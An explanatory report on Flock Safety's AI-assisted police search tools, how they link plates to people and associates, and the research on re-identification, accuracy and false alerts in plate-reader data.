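Agreement between records strengthens the evidence only when the sources are independent, and police records are often based on one another. Suppose an agency forgets to take a recovered car off a hot list. The entry sets off an alert, an officer stops the car, and the stop produces a dispatch entry and perhaps a report. A later search could find up to four records connecting the driver with a stolen car, all resulting from the same clerical error.

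### Earlier systems in Tucson and Los Angeles

Police and researchers have been working on joining records since 1997, when the University of Arizona and the Tucson Police Department began developing COPLINK. It let detectives search records from separate databases in one place. It also looked for people, vehicles and addresses that appeared in the same police reports, and gave more weight to pairs that appeared together often. Flock's tool does something similar with cars that pass the same cameras. The important difference is that someone usually had to appear in a police report before COPLINK could connect them to anybody, whereas a plate reader records every car that passes.

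Palantir's Gotham, a platform for combining and mapping data from many sources, took the approach further. The Los Angeles Police Department used Gotham, and the sociologist Sarah Brayne spent about two and a half years observing and interviewing people in and around the department. *Big Data Surveillance* (2017) describes how the software placed a person of interest at the center of a web of relatives, associates, vehicles, addresses and phone numbers. People in the outer parts of the web might never have had contact with the police. Brayne concluded that merged data had lowered the threshold for inclusion in a police database, and that police were using information that other institutions had collected for other purposes.

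Brayne found that police were doing some old things faster, such as searches, but had also adopted new practices, including automatic alerts about people they hadn't been looking for. This is evidence against vendors' frequent claim that a fusion tool only speeds up what police already do, though her study covers one department and she did the fieldwork about a decade ago.

In both COPLINK and Gotham, analysts generally decided where to look next. They could still draw a wrong conclusion from a web of links, but they had built the search themselves and seen the results along the way.

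### What changes when a model chooses the steps

In OS Investigate, the language model can set the order in which it queries several databases for one request. The records still contain the same faults, but the chance that somebody notices them changes.

When an officer searches by hand for the common name in the earlier example, he gets a list of five or six men and can see that there is a choice to make. A model that receives the same list can pick one man, use his details in the next query and write a fluent summary that omits the others. If it picks the wrong man, everything after that may be accurate but about a stranger. The profile will look consistent because the address and relatives all belong to the same man. Reading the summary more carefully won't help much, because it leaves out the step where the mistake happened.

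The order of the steps also affects who can appear in the results. Langley's armored truck example begins with cars on camera and then turns to arrest records, while the prompt for repeat arrests begins with the arrest file. A search that starts with the arrest file can only return people whom police have already arrested, no matter how many other cars were near the scene. Both orders have legitimate uses, but an officer who sees only the prompt and the answer may not know which one the model used, and could mistake a list of previously arrested people for a list of everyone who fits.

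Language models read ordinary prose much better than older database searches did, so they can use the narrative parts of case files, where much of the useful detail is. This could help with the problem of lost roles, since a narrative usually makes clear who was the victim. But a summary can leave out too much. A report that detectives questioned a man about a burglary and ruled him out can be shortened to a statement that he was questioned, which is true but omits that he was ruled out.

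A well-designed model could be more careful than a hurried officer. Flock could instruct it to compare every field, point out contradictions and stop when two people fit equally well, but nobody outside the company knows whether Flock has done so. There are no published error rates for OS Investigate, so any claim that it often or rarely identifies the wrong person is a guess.

Speed makes careful checking less likely. In *Up close*, the sponsored Police1 article about the Denver conference, Perry quotes Langley as saying the tool does in a minute what takes crime analysts days. Analysts spend some of that time working out whether two records are about the same person, though some is surely wasted on logging in to old systems. Alex Marthews, who chairs the civil liberties group Restore The Fourth, told Kresak that police have not had in-depth training in questioning a language model's findings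 and probably won't spend long doing it.

The step-by-step record that Langley promised helps only people who open it, but an officer deciding whether to knock on a door is looking at the summary. To judge a link, the officer would need to see how many candidates each step returned, which fields matched and which records the model excluded.

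## Finding a vehicle without a plate or a name

Police often start an investigation with neither a plate nor a name. A witness may remember a dark SUV with a dented bumper, or a detective may know only where and roughly when a burglary happened. Flock has built searches for both situations, and a third kind for finding people by what they are wearing. News reports tend to treat the three as one, though the searches use different data and some are much better documented than others.

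| Search | What the officer supplies | What the software searches | Flock product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle by appearance | A description, such as color, type or damage | Images from plate readers and video cameras | FreeForm, announced in February 2025 |
| Pattern search | A place, a period and a behavior | Stored vehicle scans, sometimes with police records | OS Investigate, in testing in August 2026 |
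| Person by description | Clothing or other visible details | Video cameras only, according to Flock | FreeForm, and by one account OS Investigate |

### Describing a car in words

In FreeForm, Flock's plain-language search, an officer types a description and looks through the images the software picks out. Flock Safety (2025) gave two examples at the launch, "blue SUV with a racing stripe" and "white F-150 with a ladder in the back." Vehicle results come from both plate readers and video cameras, according to the product page *Flock FreeForm*. Officers can also search cameras owned by other agencies, campuses, businesses or neighboring properties, if the owners have agreed to share them.

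Some of these searches need only details that the cameras already record, which include body type, color, roof racks and aftermarket wheels, according to BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*. A search for a blue SUV could look up the recorded color and body type. A ladder in a truck bed is harder to find, because a developer is unlikely to have set up a field for it. Flock's page doesn't explain how FreeForm handles such requests. Programs of this kind usually turn the words and each picture into lists of numbers, then rank the pictures by how closely their numbers match those for the words.

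A ranked search returns its best matches whether or not the wanted car is among them, unless the developer sets a minimum score. Flock's page quotes an operator with the police in Elk Grove who sometimes had 6,000 hits to look through, and who can now click one button "and have 3 cars pop up." This saves a lot of work if the right car is one of the three, but we can't tell from the quotation how often it was. An officer who sees only three pictures also has little sense of how many similar cars the software left out.

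In slides for New Mexico legislators, Flock Safety described searches by vehicle features, time and location as "objective, investigative evidence." Time and location are fairly objective, but vehicle features can require judgement, such as whether a bumper counts as damaged or whether a car under a streetlight is black or dark blue. Software makes the first classification. Police have always had similar trouble with witnesses' descriptions, so this is the least novel of the three searches.

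Flock advertises vehicle searches by appearance with the slogan "No Plate? No Problem," as Chemello shows in *Surprise, Surprise* (2026). An officer who finds a truck by its ladder usually gets its plate too, because the plate reader stores the two together. The officer can then run any ordinary plate search.

### What the pattern prompts ask for

An officer can run a pattern search without describing the vehicle. The officer supplies a place, a time period and a behavior, and the tool returns vehicles or people that fit. The Next Web reports that 19 of the prewritten prompts focus on patterns and that 14, about a fifth of the total, need no plate, name or description.

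One published example prompt, quoted by Gizmodo, searches for possible "witnesses based on vehicles most seen in [neighborhood]." It also has blanks for a time of day and a period, given as the last 14 days. Another prompt flags vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days.

The witness prompt resembles the existing detective practice of returning to a scene at the same hour on another day to talk to people who pass. Someone who drives by every evening may well have noticed something. But a car that cameras recorded often over two weeks may not have been there on the night of the incident. A list of frequently seen vehicles also doesn't identify their drivers as witnesses, so how they are treated depends on how the officer interprets the list.

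Some departments may also be unable to search the full 14 days requested in the prompt. On August 13, 2026, Flock announced that it would cut its default retention period to seven days. A department that keeps scans for only a week can't search two weeks of its own scans.

Published accounts don't explain the purpose of the shop prompt, though organized shoplifting is a reasonable guess. The prompt could match a thief working through a retail district, but also anyone doing weekend errands. The Next Web points out that repeated trips through a shopping district aren't evidence of a crime. Roadside cameras record cars going past, and the accounts don't explain how the tool distinguishes a car that "visited" from one that drove down the same street.

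Gizmodo reports that the tool filters out buses, semi-trucks, business-owned vans and trailers. This makes sense because a city bus can pass the same corner dozens of times a day and would crowd other vehicles out of a list of the most frequent ones. The filter suggests that somebody at Flock had noticed how many innocent vehicles a pattern search picks up. It removes only some of them, since a person who delivers meals in their own car presumably stays in the results. It is also a poor fit for the witness prompt, because a bus driver on a regular route might be the best witness available.

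Chad Marlow, an attorney at the ACLU, told WIRED that asking the software whether it sees any criminal patterns and telling it to find some would "produce two different things." This is plausible because language models are generally built to carry out requests, and asking for suspicious vehicles encourages the model to name some. Nobody has published a test of this on OS Investigate, and Flock might have included hidden instructions for the model to say when nothing stands out.

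The ACLU criticized Flock in July 2025 for an earlier analysis that searched driving patterns for signs of suspicious behavior. The newer tool makes such searches easier, because an officer can edit a ready-made request in ordinary language. Unlike a hot list check, a pattern search doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular vehicle or even know that a crime has happened.

### Why a few sightings can single out a car

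A vehicle's movements can identify it because each additional sighting rules out most of the remaining candidates. In a hypothetical city with 100,000 cars, where each camera records 3 percent of them in a given hour, about 3,000 cars would pass the first camera in that hour. If cars moved independently, about 90 of those would also pass a second camera in another given hour, and about three of the 90 would pass a third. A fourth sighting would probably leave only the car being sought.

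Real drivers aren't independent, since commuters share roads and working hours. The best-known test of how much this matters in real records is a 2013 study by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, summarized in The Journalist's Resource's *Unique in the crowd*. They used 15 months of phone data for about 1.5 million people in a small European country, which recorded each person's location by the hour and the nearest antenna. They picked a few random points from one person's trace and checked whether anyone else's trace contained them. Four points were enough to single out 95 percent of people.

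Researchers call this share the "unicity" of a dataset, meaning the fraction of traces that can be singled out from a given number of their points, chosen at random. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) measured it for a million phone users with different numbers of points. *Quantifying privacy vulnerability of individual mobility traces* (Gao, Sun and Cai, 2019) did much the same with plate-reader data. It used a month of scans from Guangzhou, China, covering 260 million records of 14 million vehicles at 516 camera sites, and tested a random sample of the vehicles.

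| Study | Compared with | Each point gives | Points known | Singled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Montjoye and colleagues, 2013 | 1.5 million phone users | Antenna and hour | 4 | 95% |
| Farzanehfar and colleagues | 1 million phone users | Antenna and hour | 2 | 69% |
| Farzanehfar and colleagues | 1 million phone users | Antenna and hour | 3 | 93% |
| Farzanehfar and colleagues | 1 million phone users | Antenna and hour | 4 | 98% |
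| Gao and colleagues | 100,000 vehicles | Camera site and half-day | 5 | About 90% |

Gao and colleagues' result is the most relevant to Flock, but it is also the easiest to overstate because their sample contained only one in 140 vehicles. A car that shared its five sightings with 14 others in the full data would still have about a 90 percent chance of looking unique in the sample, because probably none of the 14 would be in it. The researchers also found that the number of vehicles matching a single sighting grew roughly in proportion to the number of vehicles in the data.

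Researchers have long disagreed about how much a dataset's size protects the people in it. El Emam and colleagues estimated that four points would single out as few as 1 percent of about 20 million people, which would make large datasets fairly safe. Farzanehfar and colleagues tested that method on their own data, where two points singled out 86 percent of people in a group of 200,000. From that figure, the method predicted 30 percent for a million people, but the true figure was about 70 percent. They also proved that the method always gives the lowest estimate possible. Their own model estimates that four points would single out 93 percent of 60 million people, although they could prove only that the figure is at least 22 percent. The measurements, which go up to a million people, are more convincing than either extrapolation, and they show that the share of people singled out falls slowly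 as the dataset grows.

The half-day periods in the Guangzhou test also make vehicles look more alike than they do in the raw data. Plate readers record the time to the second, and Gao and colleagues note that one sighting that precise is enough to single out most vehicles. An investigator's ability to single out a car by its movements therefore depends a good deal on how precisely they know the times. A time-stamped video of a getaway car helps much more than knowing that a burglary happened sometime overnight.

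*Re-identification of Vehicular Location-Based Metadata* (2017) examined 131 million taxi traces and also found vehicle movements highly unique. Taxis are a poor stand-in for family cars, though, because they drive all day and go wherever their passengers want.

All these studies start with particular places and times and count how many traces contain them. A pattern prompt such as "three or more shops in three days" doesn't specify which shops or exact times, and in a large city it could fit thousands of cars. So the research gives good reason to believe that a handful of known sightings can pick one car out of a large network, but no reason to believe that a vague description of somebody's behavior will pick out the right one.

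### What a thin camera network misses

A phone leaves a trace wherever its owner uses it, but a plate reader records only the cars that pass it. A town with a dozen cameras can record a car at no more than a dozen places. Having fewer points makes people harder to single out. In the phone data, four points were enough to single out 98 percent of people, while two were enough for 69 percent.

Camera locations also matter. Three cameras along one main road record the same trip three times, and most of the traffic around that car will have passed all three as well. Gao and colleagues found that consecutive sightings left many more matching vehicles than the same number scattered through the month. When they compared several sightings, vehicles from outside Guangzhou were harder to tell apart than local ones, because many visitors had entered and left by the same highways.

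*Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks* (2025) found that people who often went to places few others visited were easier to re-identify. A GPS device records those places automatically, but a network of roadside cameras records them only if a camera is there. Percentages from phone and GPS studies are therefore probably too high for a small American town, though perhaps not by much for a city with hundreds of cameras.

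Gaps in camera coverage distort the results of a pattern search as well as thinning them out. A list of the vehicles "most seen" in a neighborhood partly reflects who lives next to a camera. A retired couple on the corner may appear every time they go out for groceries, while a family two streets away never appears. An officer could mistake the couple's high count for unusual activity. To interpret the list properly, the officer would need a map of the cameras and some idea of how often an ordinary resident appears.

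### A car's trace and the person driving

In most privacy research, someone starts with unnamed traces and tries to work out whose they are. This is harder than the high uniqueness figures suggest. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018), a survey of the field, describes a comparison of seven leading methods in which the best re-identified only about 20 percent of people. In another study, the most accurate method correctly identified 9 of 172 drivers.

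People in a plate reader database are easier to identify than those low success rates suggest, because the methods had to work out identity from movement alone. Every readable plate scan already contains a plate number, so once a search has singled out a vehicle, police can find its registered owner by looking up one more record.

But the owner may not have been driving. A phone usually belongs to one person, while a couple may share a car or lend it to an adult son. The car's trace then mixes several people's routines, and a pattern in it may not describe any of them. If one partner drives past a school every morning and the other drives past a bar every night, the trace shows one vehicle doing both.

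### Finding people by description

FreeForm can also search for people. Flock's product page gives the example "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" and states that results about people come from video feeds. According to TechRadar's account of WIRED's September report, a free-form query for anything passing through the frame likewise needs a full video camera. A town that has bought only plate readers therefore probably can't run this search on its own cameras, although its officers may be able to run it on someone else's.

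In the logs that 404 Media reviewed, officers also used it to look for a "heavy-set male with a black and white hat," for tattoos and for particular sports shirts. These searches usually covered fewer cameras than vehicle searches do, but some covered many hundreds at once. Some descriptions narrow the search much more than others. A distinctive tattoo might fit one person in a city, while "person wearing orange vest and construction hat" would fit everyone on a road crew.

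Some of the searches also referred to signs of a person's political affiliation. When Flock launched FreeForm, it promised a moderation policy to prevent "subjective and invasive searches," which should cover political searches. In a more recent statement to Crimmins (2026), reported in *How do you solve a problem like Flock?*, Flock mentioned blocks only on searches related to race, skin tone or ethnicity. Before relying on the policy, an auditor should ask for the full list of blocked subjects and test a few political terms in the search tool.

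Police have also searched for people by their conduct. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) reports on 1,200 logs in which police used loitering labels to pull up footage of people in cars and on foot. "Loitering" is a judgement about how long someone may reasonably stay in one place, and a man waiting for a late bus can look the same as a man watching a house. OS Investigate's pattern prompts also begin with behavior and no known suspect. However, police carried out the searches Corvin describes, while the only evidence so far for the pattern prompts is the interface code.

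At a Senate hearing on September 23, 2026, which Langley declined to attend, Hawley quoted a letter in which Langley wrote that it is "possible to search for humans in images taken by Flock cameras." Crimmins contrasts this with the statement on Flock's website that its cameras "are not designed to search for people." Flock told her that people search works only on cameras other than plate readers, and only with things visible in the footage, such as glasses or the color of a shirt. It doesn't use a biometric template, meaning a stored measurement of a face or body.

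The letter revealed less than it seemed to at the hearing, because Flock advertises the same search on its product page. The company's distinction between camera types is also real, and two separate accounts of the software support it. But the website's general statement about "Flock cameras" is misleading, because Flock also sells video cameras and has built a search that lets police look for people on them by details such as a red coat.

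Without facial recognition, police can't learn a person's name from a single picture of them in a red coat. This matters less if police want to follow the person for an afternoon, because they can look for the coat, which the person will probably keep wearing. The description may be useless the next day.

### The AI watch list

All these searches use stored images. In September 2026, WIRED also reported on an "AI-powered watch list" in Flock's police software. Few details are available outside WIRED's report, but Flock's product page describes what is probably the same feature or a similar one. Officers can set FreeForm to notify them when something that may match a description they entered comes into view, so nobody has to watch every video feed.

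A hot list also sends alerts, but it compares the characters on plates, so apart from misreads and partial matches, a plate is either on the list or it isn't. A description can fit many people, so a standing alert for a man in a blue shirt could go off for every man in a blue shirt until somebody cancels it. Flock advertises the feature under the heading "Get Alerts When Your Suspect Appears," but the text below more accurately describes the results as "potentially relevant matches." An officer who has read only the heading might approach a stranger with far too much confidence that he is the suspect.

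The Next Web and Gizmodo don't mention a watch list when describing OS Investigate, so there is no good reason to treat the two as one product. But Engadget, citing WIRED, reports that OS Investigate can search for people by physical description within an area drawn on a map. That may be FreeForm running inside the newer tool, or a separate function that does something similar. A defence lawyer whose client came to police attention through a description should find out which product the officer used, because the two may keep different logs, and one log could omit searches made in the other product.

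## From a vehicle to a driver, relatives and associates

A vehicle search normally ends with a plate. According to The Next Web, which relays WIRED's findings, OS Investigate can go on to link that plate to names, addresses, relatives, phone numbers and online accounts. A search for a car can therefore turn up people who have never driven past a camera.

### How a plate leads to a name

Each state keeps a registration record for every plate, with the owner's name and address. Police have searched these records for decades, usually one plate at a time. Data brokers sell similar information. TLOxp, a product of the credit bureau TransUnion, can include addresses, social media data and vehicle ownership, according to 404 Media. In the leaked material about Nova, Flock's earlier product, an employee named TransUnion and Equifax as examples of commercial data sources. Published accounts don't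 show which source OS Investigate uses to find a car's owner, but it may plausibly be a broker's file.

Other records identify a driver's relatives. The same employee listed marriage licenses, property records and campaign finance records among Nova's sources. A marriage license names both spouses, and a deed may name everyone who owns a house. Brokers presumably also guess at relationships from shared surnames and addresses, so they could list a former roommate as a relative. A woman who has no car and no police record could therefore appear in a search because her brother's car passed a camera.

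Flock Safety advertised Nova as a way for agencies to "move beyond simply identifying vehicles" and connect people, locations and past data.

### Why the owner may not be the driver

*The Growing Surveillance Network in the USA*, an article from the security research company IPVM, argues that every plate reading is a record of a specific person, because the law requires a plate to identify the vehicle's owner. This is a good answer to the claim that plate data is anonymous. But the owner may be a rental company, an employer or a parent rather than the driver. In the story Schneier quotes, the writer whom police arrested after the "34 DTM" mix-up was apparently driving a car on loan from its manufacturer, so an accurate ownership record would have listed a company.

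The camera can't show who was driving either. Flock Safety says its plate readers do not identify "who is inside a vehicle," so an officer needs other evidence, such as a witness or a clear video from a gas station. News accounts obscure this by describing OS Investigate as a tool that connects plates to drivers. If the tool's summaries also say "driver," an officer could easily take that as an established fact. When a man has borrowed his neighbor's truck, everything the search returns will be about the neighbor.

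### The associate search

An officer can also enter a plate and search for other vehicles that often appear near it. According to WIRED's published findings, the search is set to return up to 20 vehicles that the same cameras recorded within two minutes of the first vehicle at least three times, with a confidence score above 0.75. Kresak says the tool ranks these "associates" by how often they appear together at the same camera.

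Public accounts do not explain the confidence score, and nothing published supports reading 0.75 as a 75 percent chance that two drivers know each other. Nobody has published a test of how many links above the threshold are real. An agency considering the tool should ask Flock for a written definition of the score and the results of any such test.

The other settings are clearer but still incomplete. The accounts don't specify whether a single shared trip past three cameras on one road counts as one joint sighting or three, or the period in which the three sightings must fall.

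These accounts are also imprecise about whether the results are plates or names. Kresak writes of "drivers' 'associates'," which sounds like a list of people, and Engadget reports that cross-referencing can lead to a potential witness's relatives "and even friends." The Next Web describes the results as vehicles seen near the plate, to which the tool can then attach names. The Next Web's reading is more likely, because a camera can only record that two cars passed. The friends Engadget mentions could come from these vehicle links or from a broker's file.

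It's unclear whether OS Investigate adds the owners' names automatically. If it does, a search that returns 20 plates also identifies their owners, without anyone deciding which ones to look up. An auditor should find out whether this happens.

### What Convoy Search already did

Flock has offered a search of this kind since about 2021. Government Technology's *Flock Safety Gives Users Expanded Vehicle Location Abilities* describes the launch of "convoy analysis," a tool for finding accomplices that was part of a package costing $2,500 to $5,000 a year. Car thieves may arrive in one car and leave in two, so a search on the stolen car's plate might turn up the car they came in. This use is sensible because the officer starts with a known crime and has a specific reason to expect a second car.

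The feature later became known as Convoy Search. It takes one plate and returns others that often appear near it, according to Have I Been Flocked's *Search Types*, a guide by critics of the company who collect police search logs. They warn that the links may be coincidental. Jay Stanley of the ACLU wrote in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* (2025) that the feature put Flock "squarely in the business of tracking people's associations."

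The associate search may be Convoy Search under another name, or a new version of it. Published accounts don't include Convoy Search's thresholds, so nobody outside the company can compare the calculations. The larger difference is that OS Investigate can look up names itself, while an officer using Convoy Search had to take the plates to another system to get them.

That makes it easy for one search to involve a great many people. Suppose a search returns 20 vehicles with 20 different owners, and a broker lists five relatives for each. The officer now has details of up to 120 people, all because of one plate. (The five relatives are an invented figure, but not an extravagant one.)

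### Why neighbors, colleagues and commuters appear linked

Cars can pass the same cameras at the same times because their drivers have similar routines. Neighbors may share the only road out of their subdivision. Nurses on the same shift leave the hospital parking lot at about the same time, and parents arrive at a school within a few minutes of each other.

A hypothetical example gives some idea of how often this could happen. Suppose 300 commuters pass one camera every working morning, each at a random moment in the same 20 minutes. On any given day, any particular pair of them has about a 19 percent chance of passing within two minutes of each other.

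| Scans cover | Chance that two commuters pass close together at least three times | Strangers linked to one driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5 working days | 5% | About 15 |
| 20 working days | 76% | About 230 |

The confidence score may remove many of these links, and a rule requiring several different cameras would too. But real commuters keep more regular hours than the ones in the example, so two people with the same habits would meet even more often. The limit of 20 results shortens the list without making the remaining links more meaningful. Ranking by frequency could even put a stranger with the same working hours above a close friend who visits once a month.

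Shorter retention helps considerably here, because a search under Flock's new seven-day default would normally cover only five working days. Agencies can choose to keep scans longer.

The lack of a link is also weak evidence that two people don't know each other. Two people who always travel in the same car will never appear as associates, and neither will friends who live where there are no cameras.

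Some links reflect real relationships, and these can be more sensitive than coincidental ones. Cars that leave a church together every Sunday may well belong to people who know each other. Alex Marthews of Restore The Fourth gave Kresak the example of Calvary Chapel San Jose, which held indoor services in defiance of COVID rules. The government later used phone-location data to monitor who was there. Plate scans from a camera near the entrance could serve the same purpose.

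Even a correct link can lead police to the wrong conclusion. In a Texas case, federal agents knew that a driver named Schott had met a woman before the two drove to a business meeting together, according to Reason (2025). Police shared information about him in a WhatsApp group for suspicious vehicles, and a sheriff's deputy pulled him over. He was on a work trip, and the agents had misinterpreted the meeting with the woman. *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns* (Stanley, 2026) reports that a jury later sided with him. The case grew out of Border Patrol surveillance, and there is no sign that it involved OS Investigate.

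### The prompt that starts with repeat arrests

The prewritten prompt for repeat arrests begins with people instead of cars. It is a request for people arrested more than twice in two years, a map of their homes and a "workup" on three of them. The accounts don't explain how the tool chooses the three or what a workup contains.

An arrest without a conviction is fairly weak evidence that someone committed a crime. It shows that an officer believed there was probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis to think the person had committed one. A court needs far stronger proof to convict, and the arrest file often doesn't show how the case ended. In *Schware v. Board of Bar Examiners* (1957), a case about admission to the legal profession, the US Supreme Court wrote that an arrest alone has "very little, if any, probative value" in showing misconduct.

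Arrest records can help police decide whom to check first. A detective investigating six garage burglaries might reasonably start with people recently arrested for burgling garages nearby, though she would still need evidence connecting one of them to these burglaries. But the prompt, as The Next Web describes it, starts with the number of arrests rather than a particular incident, so three arrests for trespassing could count as much as three for armed robbery. An officer can edit the prompt to name an offense, but the ready-made version apparently doesn't require one.

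The number of arrests also depends partly on where police patrol. Two people may use the same drug equally often, but the one who lives on a heavily patrolled block is more likely to be arrested. Stanley raised a similar concern in 2025 about algorithms trained on criminal histories, in which low-income neighborhoods and communities of color are overrepresented. This prompt would have the problem even with a model that wasn't trained on criminal histories, because it uses the arrest count directly.

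Lists of this kind can also create a feedback loop. In her study of the Los Angeles police, Sarah Brayne described a points system for ranking people, in which every police contact added a point. Officers focused more on people with high scores, which led to more contacts and raised their scores further.

Searches of travel patterns could have a similar effect. In another Border Patrol case that Stanley describes, a local officer stopped a driver for a small furniture-moving company. A search of his truck found nothing illegal, but police arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. If a department loaded that arrest into OS Investigate, it would count toward the total of three.

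Mapping homes adds a practical risk. Even if the address in an arrest record is still correct, other people probably live there, and a workup that includes relatives would cover some of them.

### Does Flock track people?

In mid-November 2026, Flock Safety's *Safety Is a Fundamental Right* still contained the company's assurance that it cannot identify or track individuals. Cities repeat similar assurances. The City of El Paso's *FLOCK Cameras, Public Safety, and Privacy* (2026) correctly says that the cameras do not identify drivers or passengers, but it wrongly says that they capture plates "after a crime occurs." They capture plates whether or not a crime has occurred.

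A Flock FAQ on a police page of the City of Bloomington contains another promise, about names and addresses.

| Flock's statement | The published functions | Does the statement hold? |
|---|---|---|
| "Flock cannot recognize, identify, or track individuals" | OS Investigate can attach a name and address to a plate | For a plate reader alone, mostly. For Flock's products together, no |
| Its plate readers do not identify "who is inside a vehicle" | A plate leads to an owner, who may not be the driver | Yes |
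| Its plate readers do not "continuously track people or vehicles" | Stored scans show where and when a car passed each camera | Yes, but the scans can still reveal much of a route |
| Flock "will never record names, phone numbers, or addresses" | OS Investigate can retrieve all three from other sources | Perhaps for the cameras, but a resident could easily take it to mean more |

Flock describes OS Investigate as a "separate product" from its plate readers, Gizmodo reports. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks every roadside camera comes with a file on each driver. A town can buy the cameras without the AI tool, and the cameras alone don't identify anyone by name. Police could already look up a car's owner before Flock existed.

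It is a poor defense of the first statement in the table, though, because that statement is about "Flock," not its plate readers. Flock is more careful on its newer page, where it limits its claims to "Flock LPR" and calls that one part of a larger platform. The company is much less careful in its advertising. Flock Safety quotes a customer who "tracked them across the city," meaning vehicles with suspects inside, and the IPVM article quotes Flock telling officers in an FAQ that plate readers can "pinpoint the suspect's last known location."

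An officer who already knows whose car it is can track that person without OS Investigate. In August 2026, Florida authorities arrested an officer over more than 700 unauthorized searches for his estranged wife's vehicle, according to Fortune. The searches ran from September 2024 to June 2026, averaging more than one a day. In Wisconsin, a police affidavit accuses an officer of using Flock to check whether his ex-girlfriend had gone to an abortion clinic, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. These are accusations, but the searches they describe make sense only if plate data can reveal a person's movements as well as a car's.

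Officers may also trust the record of a car more than its driver. Grace Knowles, a Virginia woman, told Stanley that an officer stopped her during a road trip in September 2025 over "suspicious travel patterns." His system had no camera sightings of her in New Orleans, so he thought she was lying about having been there. He relaxed after she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. Her account doesn't identify the software.

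Noel Pichardo, the former police officer who reviewed the prompts for WIRED, thought OS Investigate sounded "completely insane," according to Engadget, and couldn't see how anyone could deny that Flock "literally tracks people." He is right in the ordinary sense of the word, since most people would say police can track a woman if they can list the places her car has been and know that it is hers. Flock's denial is true only if tracking means watching someone continuously or recognizing their face.

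A serving officer, whom Engadget doesn't name, was "slightly uncomfortable" with the search for witnesses but thought police needed "every tool available."

The ACLU's main objection, which holds however "track" is defined, is that the tool moves from investigating suspicious people to "deciding who is suspicious," as Stanley told Kresak. His colleague Chad Marlow told WIRED that the apparent lack of limits on prompts lets officers go fishing for crimes. The objection applies more clearly to the repeat-arrest prompt, which doesn't need a crime to start from, than to the associate search, where an officer may have good reason to suspect the car whose plate they enter. But the officer has no such reason to look at the owners of the other 20 vehicles until the search links them to that car.

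## How good the leads are

Nobody seems to have published a test of OS Investigate's accuracy. The Next Web's account of WIRED's reporting gives no accuracy figure and cautions that the tool's results are leads, not proof. A useful test would measure how often the people and vehicles in the results were connected to the crime, and how often the tool missed those that were. For now, the closest evidence comes from ordinary plate readers and from police analysts who search merged records by hand. That evidence suggests that such tools help solve some cases, and that officers sometimes treat a result as much stronger evidence than it is.

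### Solved cases

In November 2026, Flock launched a searchable collection of more than 3,000 cases in which police used its products to find suspects, stolen vehicles or missing people (Roebuck, 2026, *From missing children to homicide suspects*, Police1). The collection is decent evidence that the products can help, but it can't be used to calculate a success rate because it leaves out unsuccessful searches.

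The figure of 3,000 is probably far below the number of cases in which plate readers have contributed something. Over just two months, Los Angeles police recovered 337 stolen vehicles after plate reader alerts, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General, and those alerts came from another company's cameras.

"Contributed" is a broad term, though. A detective who already knows a suspect's name and car may run the plate to confirm where he was, and the case then counts as one that Flock's technology helped solve. Measuring what the cameras added requires an estimate of how many cases police would have solved without them.

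Flock made a much bolder claim in early 2024, when it announced that police solve 10 percent of reported crime in the United States with its technology. That is hard to believe, because police solve few reported crimes by any means. FBI figures for 2022 show that they cleared roughly 37 percent of violent crimes and 12 percent of property crimes, which are far more common, so they solved only about one reported crime in six overall. If Flock was counting the same crimes, its cameras would have helped solve well over half of the crimes that American police solved, even though many places had no Flock cameras.

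The claim came from a study that Flock employees conducted and two outside academics oversaw. One of the academics, the criminologist Johnny Nhan, later told 404 Media that police departments' records were too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistical analysis.

Independent research has found smaller and more mixed benefits. In an experiment published in 2011, Cynthia Lum and colleagues picked 30 high-crime spots in two neighboring Virginia jurisdictions and sent officers with plate readers to a random half of them. They found no clear effect on crime. Random assignment makes the design strong, but the experiment tested whether patrols with a handful of car-mounted readers deter crime, which has little bearing on whether a detective with a national network solves more burglaries.

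More relevant evidence comes from studies of real-time crime centers, where analysts watch cameras and search plate scans and police records while officers are still responding to a call. Rob Guerette and Kimberly Przeszlowski compared violent crime cases in Miami that had a center's help with similar cases that didn't, and reported in 2023 that the odds of clearing a case were about 66 percent higher with help. Rachael Arietti's 2024 study of Chicago, which made use of police districts opening their centers at different times, found clearance rates about 5 percent higher for violent crime and 12 percent higher for property crime. At that rate, a district that had been clearing 100 property crimes a year would clear about 112.

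Chicago's smaller numbers are probably more accurate than Miami's. Analysts in Miami could help most in cases with a nearby camera or a license plate to look up, and those cases are easier to solve even without an analyst. Matching similar cases corrects only for differences that appear in the records. Arietti's comparison avoids much of this problem, although other changes in the same districts could explain some of the gain.

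Both results support putting police records in one place. But people in those centers chose the searches, so the studies don't test how well a language model would choose them. Clearance is also a flawed measure of accuracy, because police normally clear a case by arresting and charging somebody, and a wrongful arrest can count as a success until somebody corrects it.

### False alerts in Roseville and Los Angeles

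Two error figures appear in almost every argument about Flock, and the letter from Senator Josh Hawley's office includes both. One is that 71 percent of alerts at a California police department were wrong, which is accurate. The other is that Los Angeles police "stopped" 161 vehicles after cameras wrongly flagged them as stolen, which doesn't quite match what the auditors found.

According to Carscoops (2026), the 71 percent comes from the Roseville police review, whose records Business Insider obtained. It is a share of alerts, not of all the plates the cameras read. Jalopnik's headline, *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right 29% Of The Time*, confuses the two.

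Red Banyan's *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, a blog post by a public relations firm that sells crisis advice to technology companies, gives more detail. Flock replied that Roseville is unusual because its cameras are older, sit higher and farther from the road than the company recommends, and photograph only the backs of cars. That may well be true, but it is not very reassuring for merged searches, because an officer in another town who searches Roseville's scans can't easily tell that they came from poorly placed cameras.

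The same post describes a resident whose plate the cameras misread at least six times. A dispatch supervisor wrote that staff had memorized the plate by then. Carscoops describes a case in which the software kept reading a 9 as an 8 and so mistook an innocent driver's plate for a stolen car's.

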